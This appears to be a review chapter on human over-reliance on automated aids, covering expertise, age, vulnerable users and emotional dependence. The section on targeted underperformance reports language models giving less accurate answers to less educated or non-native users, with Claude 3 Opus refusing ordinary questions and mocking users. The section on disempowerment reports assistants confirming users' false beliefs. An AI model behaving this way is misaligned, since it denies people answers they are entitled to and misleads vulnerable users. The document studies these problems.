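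Both the newest and the most experienced staff often handed tickets back, apparently for different reasons. New staff tended to hand back tickets that took their peers an average of nine minutes longer to resolve, which suggests they found these tickets difficult. The tickets that the most experienced staff handed back took no longer than the ones they attempted. In interviews, the most experienced staff said they understood how the company's systems affected one another and felt responsible if a repair brought down an important server. One, with 13 years' experience, said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

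In the Theory of Technology Dominance, novices accept an aid's recommendations because they have no better method. The new staff behaved differently. They could instead hand back a ticket with little consequence for themselves, and some thought this would be easier than repairing the damage if the tool made a mistake. A novice who must answer immediately might accept the same suggestion.

The company ran the experiment with volunteers in a single session, so the differences might fade as staff got used to the tool. It also gave junior and senior staff different tickets, but a separate analysis of mid-level staff, who all got tickets from the same pool, found a similar curve.

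Allen and Choudhury measured task experience as years in IT, which is a more basic limitation for our purposes. Someone who has repaired computer systems for 12 years has also used computers for at least that long, so either kind of experience, or both, could have produced the curve. Age probably rose with experience too, although all the participants were between 23 and 35.

### Farming experience, age and the timing of errors

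It is easier to find people who gained their task experience away from an office computer when the task is farm work. In *Understanding reliance on automation*, Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) had 60 younger and 60 older adults operate a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. Sanchez's (2006) doctoral dissertation, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, describes a similar farm-vehicle simulator in detail and also compares young farmers with people who had never operated farm vehicles.

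Participants used the arrow keys for a tracking task while watching for deer. When the detector registered a deer, an indicator turned red and displayed "AVOID", and participants pressed Enter to steer around it. They could check for deer by holding down the space bar, which revealed the view from the cab. The simulator accepted only one key at a time, so they had to stop tracking while they looked. Sanchez counted looking outside as non-reliance. Non-reliance in this sense differs from rejecting the alarm's advice, since a participant could look, see a deer and then steer around it.

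The detector made one of two types of error:

- False alarms, in which the indicator turned red for 15 seconds although there was no deer.
- Misses, in which a deer appeared for 15 seconds but the indicator stayed white.

Each farmer experienced ten errors of one type during the first 57 minutes and one error of the other type in the 58th. They received immediate feedback on each action. Failing to avoid a deer counted as a collision, and so did pressing Enter during a false alarm, so participants could not avoid collisions by obeying every alarm without looking.

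The type of error the alarm made affected when people looked outside. Sanchez found that false alarms and misses affected reliance differently, depending on whether the alarm was on. A similar, earlier experiment by Johnson may explain this. People who had experienced mostly false alarms checked more during alarms, while those who had experienced mostly misses checked more when there was no alarm. Among the younger adults, Johnson found no significant difference in overall reliance between the two groups, so counting only the total number of checks would have missed the pattern.

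Among people without farming experience, Sanchez also varied whether the errors occurred in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout. People who had seen errors more recently trusted the detector less and thought it less reliable. A comparison of experts and novices could therefore produce a false difference in trust if one group happened to see more errors near the end.

Older adults adjusted their behaviour to the detector's errors more slowly than younger adults did. They seemed just as willing to use automation if it was reliable enough to reduce their workload. A short test could therefore underestimate how well older users would adapt with more practice. Older adults may also adjust their trust more slowly. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* found that younger adults lowered their trust more after failures, although average trust did not differ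 significantly between age groups.

Farmers were less likely than non-farmers to rely on the detector's alarms, which fits the idea that people with task experience prefer their own judgement. The result does not show that the farmers were too sceptical, because looking outside was often sensible, especially for people whose detector gave false alarms.

It is also unclear what kind of experience caused the difference. Modern combines are highly automated, and Sanchez notes that the farmers already had experience with automation, although not with this detector. They may have checked its alarms because they knew about deer and harvesting, or because they had learned to do so from false alarms on their own machines. Only 20 farmers took part, all men aged 19 to 29 from the Iowa and Illinois region. A better comparison would include farmers who had driven only older machines and people who had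 used similar warning systems in another industry.

### Tutors who were no better at the task

Job titles can be a poor measure of expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Both groups had to decide whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it identified what the student did well and credited effort rather than innate ability.

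All participants completed a short training module, then judged 20 responses without help and 20 in each of four conditions that showed a label from GPT-4, a language model. The label appeared alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted phrases, or with both. The researchers arranged for 4 of the 20 labels in each condition to be wrong and for the first five always to be right.

| Share of answers | Tutors | Online participants |
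|---|---|---|
| Correct overall, no AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct overall, AI label only | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the AI was right, label only | 20.6% | 13.4% |

With the label alone, the tutors followed wrong advice less often and rejected right advice more often. Both differences were statistically significant. They were also significant when the AI highlighted phrases, with or without a written explanation, but neither was significant with a written explanation and no highlighting. Chen and colleagues did not report testing whether the differences changed between conditions.

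The over-reliance figures also include mistakes people would have made anyway. Without help, tutors made errors on 51.6% of the kind of responses the AI got wrong, and online participants on 53.6%. The wrong label therefore added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 points to the online participants'.

The two groups, which Chen and colleagues describe as experts and novices, did not differ significantly in accuracy without the AI. The tutors therefore showed no advantage at the task that could have helped them recognise the AI's errors. Applying the *d′* formula from the section on measurement to the average rates gives 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the online participants. The groups were about equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, but the tutors were less willing to accept either.

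Tutors may have been more sceptical because they considered themselves experts. But they were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, and a larger share were women. The researchers did not report computer experience, and people who do paid tasks online may be more used to following software than most people are. Always accepting the AI's label would have given 80% correct answers, so both groups would have done better by deferring more to this AI.

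### Pilots choosing between a person and an AI system

Experienced people may also be more familiar with the human alternative to an aid. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 student military pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators. In a simulated mission to attack ground targets near friendly forces, participants saw two aerial images of possible targets, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. They had five seconds to choose.

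Before each of the 64 choices, participants saw each adviser's reliability rating, which was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The researchers balanced the images so that neither was a more obvious choice. The experiment therefore measured which adviser people preferred, not whether they could spot an error.

| Adviser with the higher rating | Students choosing the human | Operational aircrew choosing the human | *p*-value for the difference |
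|---|---|---|---|
| Human controller | 76% | 89% | .03 |
| Neither | 60% | 71% | .08 |
| AI drone | 37% | 28% | .25 |

Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced group to favour the AI when the ratings were equal, but that group chose the human 71% of the time, significantly more often than chance. The students chose the human 60% of the time, which was not significantly above chance (*p* = .07). According to the abstract, the more experienced group had the stronger preference for the human, but the direct comparison between the groups was also not significant, so the evidence of a difference is weak.

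The operational aircrew did not simply avoid AI. When the drone had the higher rating, they chose it 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the students. That difference could be due to chance, but across all choices with unequal ratings, the operational aircrew chose the higher-rated adviser significantly more often than the students. They may have used the available information more consistently and chosen the human mainly when the ratings did not favor either adviser.

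All the operational aircrew had taken part in real missions of this kind, so they may have trusted the human because they knew how ground controllers worked. Age could also explain the result, since the students were 20 to 28 and the operational aircrew were 29 to 46. Because the age ranges don't overlap, statistical adjustment cannot reliably separate age from experience.

### Designing a study that separates the two

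An evaluator who wants to separate task expertise from computer experience needs to measure both and include both in the same analysis. Suppose that task skill lowers over-reliance, with a standardised coefficient of −0.3, while computer experience raises it, with a coefficient of 0.2. If the two have a correlation of .6, analysing each alone gives misleading results:

- Task skill alone: −0.3 + (0.2 × 0.6) = −0.18
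- Computer experience alone: 0.2 + (−0.3 × 0.6) = 0.02

When each is analyzed separately, task skill appears to matter much less than it does, and computer experience appears to have almost no effect. Including both in one model recovers the original coefficients, but estimating them equally precisely takes about 1.6 times as many people as if the two were uncorrelated. With a correlation of .9, it takes more than five times as many. The evaluator should therefore look for people who break the usual pattern, such as skilled clinicians who rarely use computers and computer-literate students who are new to medicine. Each group should also cover a range of ages.

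Participants should judge a set of cases without the aid before they see it. Their accuracy on these cases measures task skill better than job title or years of service does. The set must be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. A person who gets 14 of 20 cases right has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%, while a person who gets 42 of 60 right has one of about 58% to 80%. If skill is measured too crudely, some of its effect may appear as an effect of computer experience.

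The evaluator should also measure computer experience before the aid appears, separately from skill at the task. A short practical test in unfamiliar software and a record of the kinds of program people use would be more informative than years of use. Experience with similar aids needs a separate question because it may be what made the farmers different.

Participants then judge new cases with the aid, which is wrong on some of them. The order of the cases should be random for each person, so that recent errors do not affect one group more than another. A single model can then estimate how likely each person is to follow each piece of advice:

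log-odds of following = *a* + *b*₁(skill) + *b*₂(computer experience) + *w*[*c*₀ + *c*₁(skill) + *c*₂(computer experience)]

Here *w* is 1 when the advice is wrong and 0 when it is right. The model should also allow for differences between people and between cases that these measures do not capture. The two coefficients for skill distinguish better judgement from general scepticism:

| Result for task skill | Meaning |
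|---|---|
| *b*₁ near zero, *c*₁ negative | Skilled people accept right advice as often as others but reject more wrong advice |
| *b*₁ negative, *c*₁ near zero | Skilled people are more reluctant to accept any advice |
| Both negative | Skilled people are more reluctant in general, and especially when the advice is wrong |

The coefficients *b*₂ and *c*₂ have the same meanings for computer experience. In the tutoring study, the difference between tutors and online participants resembles the second row, although the tutors were not more skilled.

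To test whether the benefit of the aid rises and then falls, the evaluator must also compare each person's accuracy with and without it. This comparison needs a second set of unaided cases, because if the same set is used to measure both skill and improvement, people who were unlucky on it will seem both less skilled and more improved, even if the aid did nothing for them. The evaluator can then fit one line to people with low experience and another to people with high experience, as Allen and Choudhury did. If the benefit rises and then falls, the first line should slope upwards and the second downwards, and both slopes should be statistically significant.

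## Recognising users who are vulnerable to over-reliance

Unlike a skilled radiologist, many people who use automated aids cannot judge the advice independently, or can do so only some of the time. They are therefore more likely to follow wrong advice, and some would also suffer more from following it.

Age-related change, limited means of checking an answer, and distress or isolation can all make a user vulnerable to over-reliance. Age-related change is usually gradual and lasting, whereas distress can come and go within weeks. A person's means of checking depend on the task as well as on their language, education or disability. To recognise vulnerable users, one needs to know how closely each condition is related to over-reliance and whether the people it affects can be identified by any outward sign.

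### Age and a diabetes aid with a human face

Researchers often expect older adults to rely too much on automation because working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, tends to decline with age. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes three ways this decline could lead to over-reliance. A person may find it harder to notice an aid's error, to combine past errors into an up-to-date view of its reliability, or to think of another course of action once they know it has failed. In the last case, they could follow an aid they no longer trust.

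*Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) compared 45 students aged 18 to 26 with 45 adults aged 64 to 83. Participants imagined they had recently been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and answered 30 questions about managing it. The researchers included only people without diabetes so that the older group would not start with more knowledge of the disease.

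A third of each age group worked without an aid. The rest used a simulated smartphone app that suggested the right answer to 20 questions and a wrong answer to 10. The app showed half of these participants a picture of gears and the other half a picture of a smiling young doctor, but gave both groups the same advice. Participants could accept the advice, reject it, or first look at the other possible answers, which took 30 seconds. Pak and colleagues scored dependence on each question from 1 (rejected the advice at once) to 4 (accepted it at once). Participants who looked at the other answers first scored 2 if they then rejected the advice and 3 if they accepted it.

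| | Younger, gears | Younger, doctor | Older, gears | Older, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Dependence (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |

The picture of a doctor raised stated trust only among the younger adults, but it raised dependence in both age groups. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have missed its effect on the older adults. The doctor looked about 25, and the older adults might have reported more trust in one nearer their own age.

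Age had no significant effect on either dependence or accuracy. This is weak evidence that the age groups were alike, because only 30 people in each used the app. A comparison of that size has about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Experience with phones could also have hidden or created an age difference, and Pak and colleagues did not ask participants about it. In 2011, 52% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, compared with 11% of those over 65.

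The dependence score does not measure over-reliance. A user who immediately accepted the 20 right suggestions and immediately rejected the 10 wrong ones would average 3.0. A user who looked at the alternatives every time and then accepted every suggestion, including the 10 wrong ones, would get the same average. Pak and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted wrong suggestions. Depending on the app more was not necessarily a mistake, since the app was right on 67% of the questions and people working alone were right on about half.

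Participants' behaviour was less clearly related to their age than to how much they trusted the app compared with themselves. They agreed with the app 80% of the time when they rated their trust in it above their confidence in their own answer, and 34% of the time when they rated it below. However, they gave both ratings after choosing, so the choice may have influenced the ratings.

### How trust changes after a failure

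Older adults in the farm-vehicle simulator were slow to adjust their behaviour to the aid's errors. Slow adjustment is a more direct sign of vulnerability than high average trust, because over-reliance can only happen when the aid is wrong.

The self-driving study looked for a similar pattern in trust. Its 86 younger adults (average age 28) and 52 older adults (average age 72) each read eight short stories about someone travelling in a self-driving car. The car reached its destination in half the stories and failed in the others, for example by driving through a road closure marked only by a small cone. The stories also varied in how risky the journey was and whether the passenger had a physical impairment, such as a broken foot. After each story, participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7.

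Average trust did not differ significantly between younger and older adults, but younger adults lowered theirs more after failures (*p* = .027). For example, if younger adults' ratings fell from 5.5 to 4.0 and older adults' from 5.0 to 4.5, both groups would average 4.75.

The evidence for this difference is not strong. The researchers tested six interactions between age and the features of the stories, and this result is not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. Participants were also rating a car in a story, and someone who reports unchanged trust after reading about a failure might still grab the wheel after experiencing one.

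Even if the difference is real, age is a weak predictor of how much a particular person will trust the car. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that age group, scores on a complacency questionnaire and the features of the stories together accounted for only 3% of the variation in trust between people. The paper notes that older adults differ more from one another than younger adults do.

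Whether older adults trust automation more or less than younger adults do may depend on the technology. In a survey that the paper cites, 41% of older adults said they would be very concerned about riding in a completely self-driving vehicle if no other kind were available, compared with 21% of younger adults. But experiments with less advanced driving aids have found that older adults trust them more than younger adults do. A carmaker that knew only its customers' ages might expect older drivers to over-rely on its lane-keeping system but refuse to use its self-driving one.

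### When a user cannot easily check an answer

Checking an answer requires a second source and the ability to use it. A tenant who reads little English may be unable to check a chatbot's account of her lease against the lease itself. A man who left school at 14 may find the official guidance on a benefit but not realise that its legal wording contradicts what the chatbot told him. A blind woman who asks an AI assistant to read the dose on a medicine packet cannot look at the packet to check the answer.

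All three may be careful and sceptical people, yet they could follow a wrong answer because nothing available to them shows that it is wrong. Their vulnerability also depends on the task. The blind woman can check the assistant's arithmetic as well as anyone, and the tenant would have no difficulty with a lease in her first language. A pharmacist's telephone number could remove the problem with the medicine packet.

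Users' vulnerability to over-reliance depends on how hard it is for them to check an AI system's work, as well as on their ability. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people rely more on an AI system when its work is harder to check. A hospital doctor may only need to ask a colleague in the next room, while a patient at home may need to take a day off work and a bus journey. If the patient checks less often, the reason may be this difficulty rather than a more trusting personality.

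Access to other sources is not enough either. In the experiment with a browser extension, people who opened other websites were no more accurate, because the sources on those questions were conflicting or misleading. An evaluator can test whether a user is able to check answers by giving them a wrong one, telling them it may be wrong, and seeing whether they can find the error using their usual sources. If they can't, a warning to "check important information" will not protect them.

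### Worse answers for users with less education or English

People who have difficulty checking answers may also receive worse ones. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three language models 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They placed a short biography of an invented user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They also asked every question without a biography for comparison.

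All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. The science questions gave a less consistent picture. In one of the experiments, the researchers kept the user's hobbies and other details the same and changed only education and country:

| Science questions answered correctly | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 |
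|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| United States, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| United States, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 gave almost equally accurate answers to everyone. Claude's accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian user but by less than one point for the more educated one, so low education and foreign origin seem to have compounded each other. Llama became much less accurate when given any biography, even that of an educated American, so its results reflect its poor handling of the additional text more than its treatment of less educated users.

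Some of the lost accuracy comes from refusals, which the researchers did not count as correct answers. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell a user from a Russian village when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered the same question correctly for other users. A refusal cannot lead to over-reliance, but it leaves the user without an answer or sends them to a source that may be worse.

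Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The text used to train the models may contain prejudices against non-native speakers. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained this way could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less informed.

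The results may exaggerate what real users experience. A language model wrote many of the biographies, and some were caricatures, such as a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'". Few people introduce themselves like this before asking a science question, although some assistants now store details about their users between conversations. The researchers tested only English questions and did not vary whether users had a disability. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' March 2026 version still reports results for three models. Newer models may treat users more equally or less equally, so an organisation would need to repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

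Unequal answers can cause unequal harm even when users rely on an aid in the same way. The number of errors a person follows is

errors followed = questions asked × share of answers that are wrong × over-reliance rate.

Two people might each ask 100 questions and follow 60% of the wrong answers they receive. If 5% of the first person's answers are wrong and 20% of the second person's are, the first will follow 3 wrong answers and the second will follow 12. An evaluator who compared only their over-reliance rates would miss this difference. If the second person also had difficulty checking answers and followed 80% of the wrong ones, they would follow 16.

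Training the second person to be more sceptical could reduce the over-reliance rate, but it would not improve the aid's answers. An organisation therefore needs to measure the aid's accuracy separately for each kind of user it serves, with questions worded the way those users would word them.

### Signs of distress in 1.5 million conversations

Distress can make people vulnerable even if they would normally question advice and are able to check it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such vulnerability in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant on Claude.ai, held from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

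To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and produced ratings and summaries for the researchers. A smaller model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, including how vulnerable the user seemed:

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| None | The user is stable, with good judgement, adequate support and manageable stress |
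| Mild | The user is under some stress but copes well and still has support |
| Moderate | The user is in acute distress, faces major disruption or has impaired judgement |
| Severe | The user's capacity is severely impaired, for example in an acute crisis or immediate danger |

About one in 300 conversations was rated severe. Many users in these conversations described several crises at once, such as a bereavement, a financial collapse and a medical emergency. In conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common difficulties were isolation and relationships, followed closely by mental health problems.

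Most of these users had partial support from people or services, and more had strong support than had none. Asking whether someone has friends or family to turn to would therefore miss many people in distress. Some had a therapist but hid their symptoms.

The researchers' outcome measure was "disempowerment", not over-reliance. They divide it into false beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not authentically the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead to one of these. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's unfounded belief that his colleagues are spying on him. The disempowerment becomes actual if he then confronts them.

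False beliefs overlap with over-reliance because the user accepts something wrong, but the other forms may not. For example, some users sent a former partner a message the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying it did not sound like them, even though such a message need not contain any factual error.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with higher vulnerability ratings more often had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Among the conversations with this potential, those with higher vulnerability ratings also more often contained signs of actual disempowerment. Such signs were rare. False beliefs that users had adopted or acted on appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and actions that conflicted with users' values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

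### Why vulnerability and harm might rise together

These are correlations, so distress may not be what made users more susceptible to the assistant's influence. The subject of the conversation could explain part of the link. Disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. People in distress probably talk more about their relationships and less about software. The conversation could also cause some of the distress, for example by feeding someone's fear of being followed.

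The rating method could also produce a link between vulnerability and the potential for disempowerment, because Claude Opus 4.5 judged both from the same transcript. If it judged an assistant's replies more harshly whenever the user seemed upset, the two ratings would rise together even if distress had no effect. Researchers could test for this by having one rater see only what the user says about their circumstances and another see only the advice.

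Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The model and the human count as agreeing if the model rates a severe case as moderate, and a model rating of "mild" fails the standard only if the human chose "severe".

The researchers analysed each conversation on its own, so one conversation in 300 does not mean one user in 300. A thousand severe conversations could come from a thousand people who each had one terrible evening and might need help only that night, or from a hundred people who had ten each and might need lasting support. The researchers also cannot tell whether someone who takes bad advice in a crisis would have rejected it a month earlier, which would be the best evidence of temporary vulnerability.

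Severe distress is rare, which also limits automatic detection. Suppose a classifier screens 300,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve severe vulnerability. If it detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others, it will flag about 900 conversations correctly and 600 incorrectly. Two in five flagged conversations will therefore not involve severe vulnerability. A company might accept this error rate if it responds to a flag by offering a helpline number, but not if it responds by locking the account.

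User satisfaction would be a poor way to identify vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, since many of them regretted it.

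Signs of vulnerability became more common in these rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether more vulnerable people were leaving ratings or whether users had become more willing to talk about their problems. Any method that depends on disclosure has this limitation, because someone in crisis who only asks for help with a spreadsheet will look like any other user.

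### Emotional dependence is different from following wrong advice

Emotional dependence differs from over-reliance, and a test for one will not necessarily detect the other. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night and feels anxious when it is unavailable is emotionally dependent on it, but he may still ask his pharmacist about his medicines. An accountant who copies a wrong figure from a tax assistant is over-relying on it, but may feel no attachment to it.

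Nguyen and colleagues explain that emotional dependence is harder to define than over-reliance on advice because emotional support has no right answer to compare with. They therefore look for "emotional overreliance", meaning reliance that is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They distinguish this from vulnerability, attachment and any harm that follows.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied how emotional dependence develops. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

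Participants rated how distressed they felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they needed it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average after the first week was only 1.45. Scores after the first week strongly predicted scores at the end of the study (coefficient = 0.76), so people who became dependent early tended to remain so.

People who had used companion chatbots, such as those from Character.ai or Replika, before the study were more emotionally dependent at the end than other participants with the same first score (coefficient = 0.12, *p* = .001). Older participants were also more dependent (coefficient = 0.02, *p* < .01). Fang and colleagues do not list previous use of general assistants or the user's gender alone among the significant predictors, but either could still have an effect. Participants who heard a chatbot voice of the opposite gender to their own were more dependent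 (coefficient = 0.16) and lonelier.

The researchers randomised the trial but could not randomly assign past use of companion chatbots. People may seek out these chatbots because they already form attachments easily. Fang and colleagues suggest that participants may have carried habits from companion chatbots over to ChatGPT, but describe their analyses of personal characteristics as exploratory. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

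The random assignment gives better evidence about conversation topics. Surprisingly, for the same amount of daily use, participants assigned to discuss personal topics ended the study less emotionally dependent than those who could discuss anything (coefficient = −0.06). At high levels of use, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. A company that looked for dependent users only in intimate conversations could therefore miss people who rely heavily on a chatbot for practical decisions.

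Fang and colleagues did not test whether emotionally dependent participants followed more wrong advice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the study were also more emotionally dependent (coefficient = 0.13), so trust may connect emotional dependence with following wrong advice. But the researchers measured trust and dependence at the same time, and either could have increased the other.

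Emotional overreliance does not always come with visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. They found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm to the user's wellbeing or relationships in 12 (10.5%). At least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of emotional overreliance therefore showed no observable harm. These figures exclude any harm that users did not mention, and people who donate their conversations may differ from those who keep them private.

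### Whether to treat whole groups as vulnerable

One objection to labelling everyone over 65 or everyone with limited English as vulnerable is that such labels are inaccurate. Organisations may be tempted to use them because age, schooling and first language are easy to record. Suppose a bank has 200 customers over 65 and 800 younger ones, and that 30% of the older customers and 20% of the younger ones readily follow wrong advice from its chatbot. If the bank labels all the older customers vulnerable, it will be wrong about 140 of them. It will also miss 160 of the 220 customers who are at risk, because those 160 are younger.

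Labelling users as vulnerable can also be patronising. When Claude 3 Opus refused to answer less educated users, it sometimes explained that the question seemed too technical for someone from a small village. Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the model's responses to less educated users. The model gave other people the correct answers. An assistant that becomes more cautious with supposedly vulnerable groups could withhold information from them in the same way.

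A label may affect how well people perform. Pak and colleagues discuss stereotype threat, in which people do worse on a task because they worry about confirming a negative belief about their group. They cite research that found this effect on older adults' memory. An app that announced a switch to "senior mode" might therefore make some users less able to spot its errors, although the diabetes experiment did not test this.

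One argument for protecting vulnerable users is that people who cannot check an answer usually cannot report that it was wrong. An organisation that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly from users who were able to find the error. Waiting for evidence about each individual can also mean waiting until someone has been harmed, which is unacceptable if the first mistake could be a dangerous dose. The law also restricts the exploitation of some vulnerabilities, as "Adapting the aid to the person" explains.

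Testing the aid itself also requires information about user groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could discover the unequal answers only by comparing types of users. A hospital that refused on principle to consider language would not learn whether its chatbot gave worse answers to patients with limited English.

The objection is therefore persuasive against using group membership to decide how to treat one person, but not against using it to find out whom an aid serves badly. Where an organisation does need to identify individuals, it can look for the difficulty itself:

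| Source of vulnerability | Group label | More direct sign |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related change | Over 65 | Continues to follow the aid as before after seeing it fail |
| Limited means of checking | Limited English, little schooling or a disability | Cannot find a known error with the sources available |
| Distress or isolation | Recently bereaved or living alone | Describes a crisis and repeatedly hands over important decisions |

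These signs would also help identify a 30-year-old who ignores an aid's failures or a professor who cannot check a contract in a foreign language, without flagging the many older people and non-native speakers who have no such difficulty. But researchers have not yet shown that each sign predicts over-reliance, so an organisation should test the signs on its own users before relying on them.

A single sign of over-reliance can be misleading. For example, someone may ask a chatbot to decide what to say to their sister because they are tired, not because they have stopped trusting their own judgement. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and combine, such as growing dependence together with distress and withdrawal from other people. In their study, openly available AI models detected 12 of 14 relevant behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, but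 some of these behaviours occurred in too few users to show whether detection would work as well elsewhere.

Unlike labelling users by age, looking for such patterns requires the organisation to analyse private conversations over time, including those of people who are in no state to give careful consent. Nguyen and colleagues used donated conversations and kept them on their own computers. A company monitoring its customers would not usually have donated conversations to work with, and customers who knew that it was looking for signs of distress might stop mentioning their problems.

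## Deciding which user differences are worth measuring

An organisation could ask its staff about dozens of characteristics before giving them an automated aid, but every question takes time, some are intrusive, and many will be of little use in predicting who will follow wrong advice. The organisation can choose among demographic facts such as gender and age, psychological measures such as trust questionnaires, and records of how people behave with the aid.

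Demographic facts are the easiest to collect, but they are weak predictors. A gender difference of 0.2 standard deviations, for example, corresponds to a correlation of only about .1. Psychological measures should in principle predict better, because trust and confidence are among a person's reasons for following advice. Observed behaviour is closer still to what the organisation wants to predict, because it is a small sample of the same behaviour.

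### Propensity to trust and its scales

Propensity to trust is a person's general tendency to trust automated systems before knowing the particular one. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about technology, but they have not settled on which statements to use. In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) collected 52 scales on trust in people or machines, containing 609 statements. Only 315 fitted their definition of propensity to trust. Some of the others measured something else, such as whether people enjoy using a system.

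Their own scale measures whether people believe that automated technology is competent, well-meaning and honest, and whether they are generally willing to accept the risk of relying on it. One of the statements they considered was "Automated technological systems are very capable." The full scale has 14 statements and the short version has six. Scores on the short version correlated closely with scores on the original pool of 47 statements (*r* = .92), and people's scores were fairly stable over about a year.

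Scholz and colleagues tested the scale on 669 people in Britain. Propensity to trust technology correlated .45 with propensity to trust other people, so the two overlap but are different. People who scored high on trust in technology tended to be more interested in technology, more agreeable and more extraverted.

The researchers then tested whether the scale adds anything to a general personality test based on the HEXACO model, which covers six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Adding the new scale explained a further 1% to 10% of the variation, depending on the outcome. A predictor unrelated to the six traits would add the same amount if its correlation with the outcome were between .1 and about .3.

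However, none of the outcomes measured whether people relied on an aid's advice. Participants watched short videos of two robots and rated how much they trusted each robot and would want to use it. They also imagined a game in which they had £10 and could send part of it to a partner, either a stranger or a robot, who might return more. Propensity to trust technology was no better than propensity to trust people at predicting how much they would send to the robot.

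Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence links propensity-to-trust scales to behaviour. In Hass's experiment with skin photographs, trust questionnaires completed before the main task barely predicted use of the automation. A scale can therefore measure propensity to trust reliably and still do little to identify people who over-rely on an aid.

### The belief that automation is nearly perfect

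People often assume an automated system is perfect when they have not seen it work and have no other information about it. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* calls this the perfect automation schema, and gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its output even though it sometimes invented citations.

Questionnaires on the belief that automation performs perfectly usually separate high expectations from all-or-none thinking. A person with high expectations believes that automation will hardly ever fail. An all-or-none thinker believes that automation either works perfectly or is useless. This person might follow an aid's first mistake and then reject its good advice for weeks, yet their average reliance over a month could look ordinary.

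Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar sequence in people generally. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, participants with no experience of an aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, but after using it they relied on it too little, even when it performed better than they did. This under-reliance disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own. Feedback does not always work so well. In the soldier-spotting experiments, most students preferred their own answers even after learning that the detector was far better. Where feedback does work, an organisation may gain more by giving it to everyone than by measuring each person's expectations.

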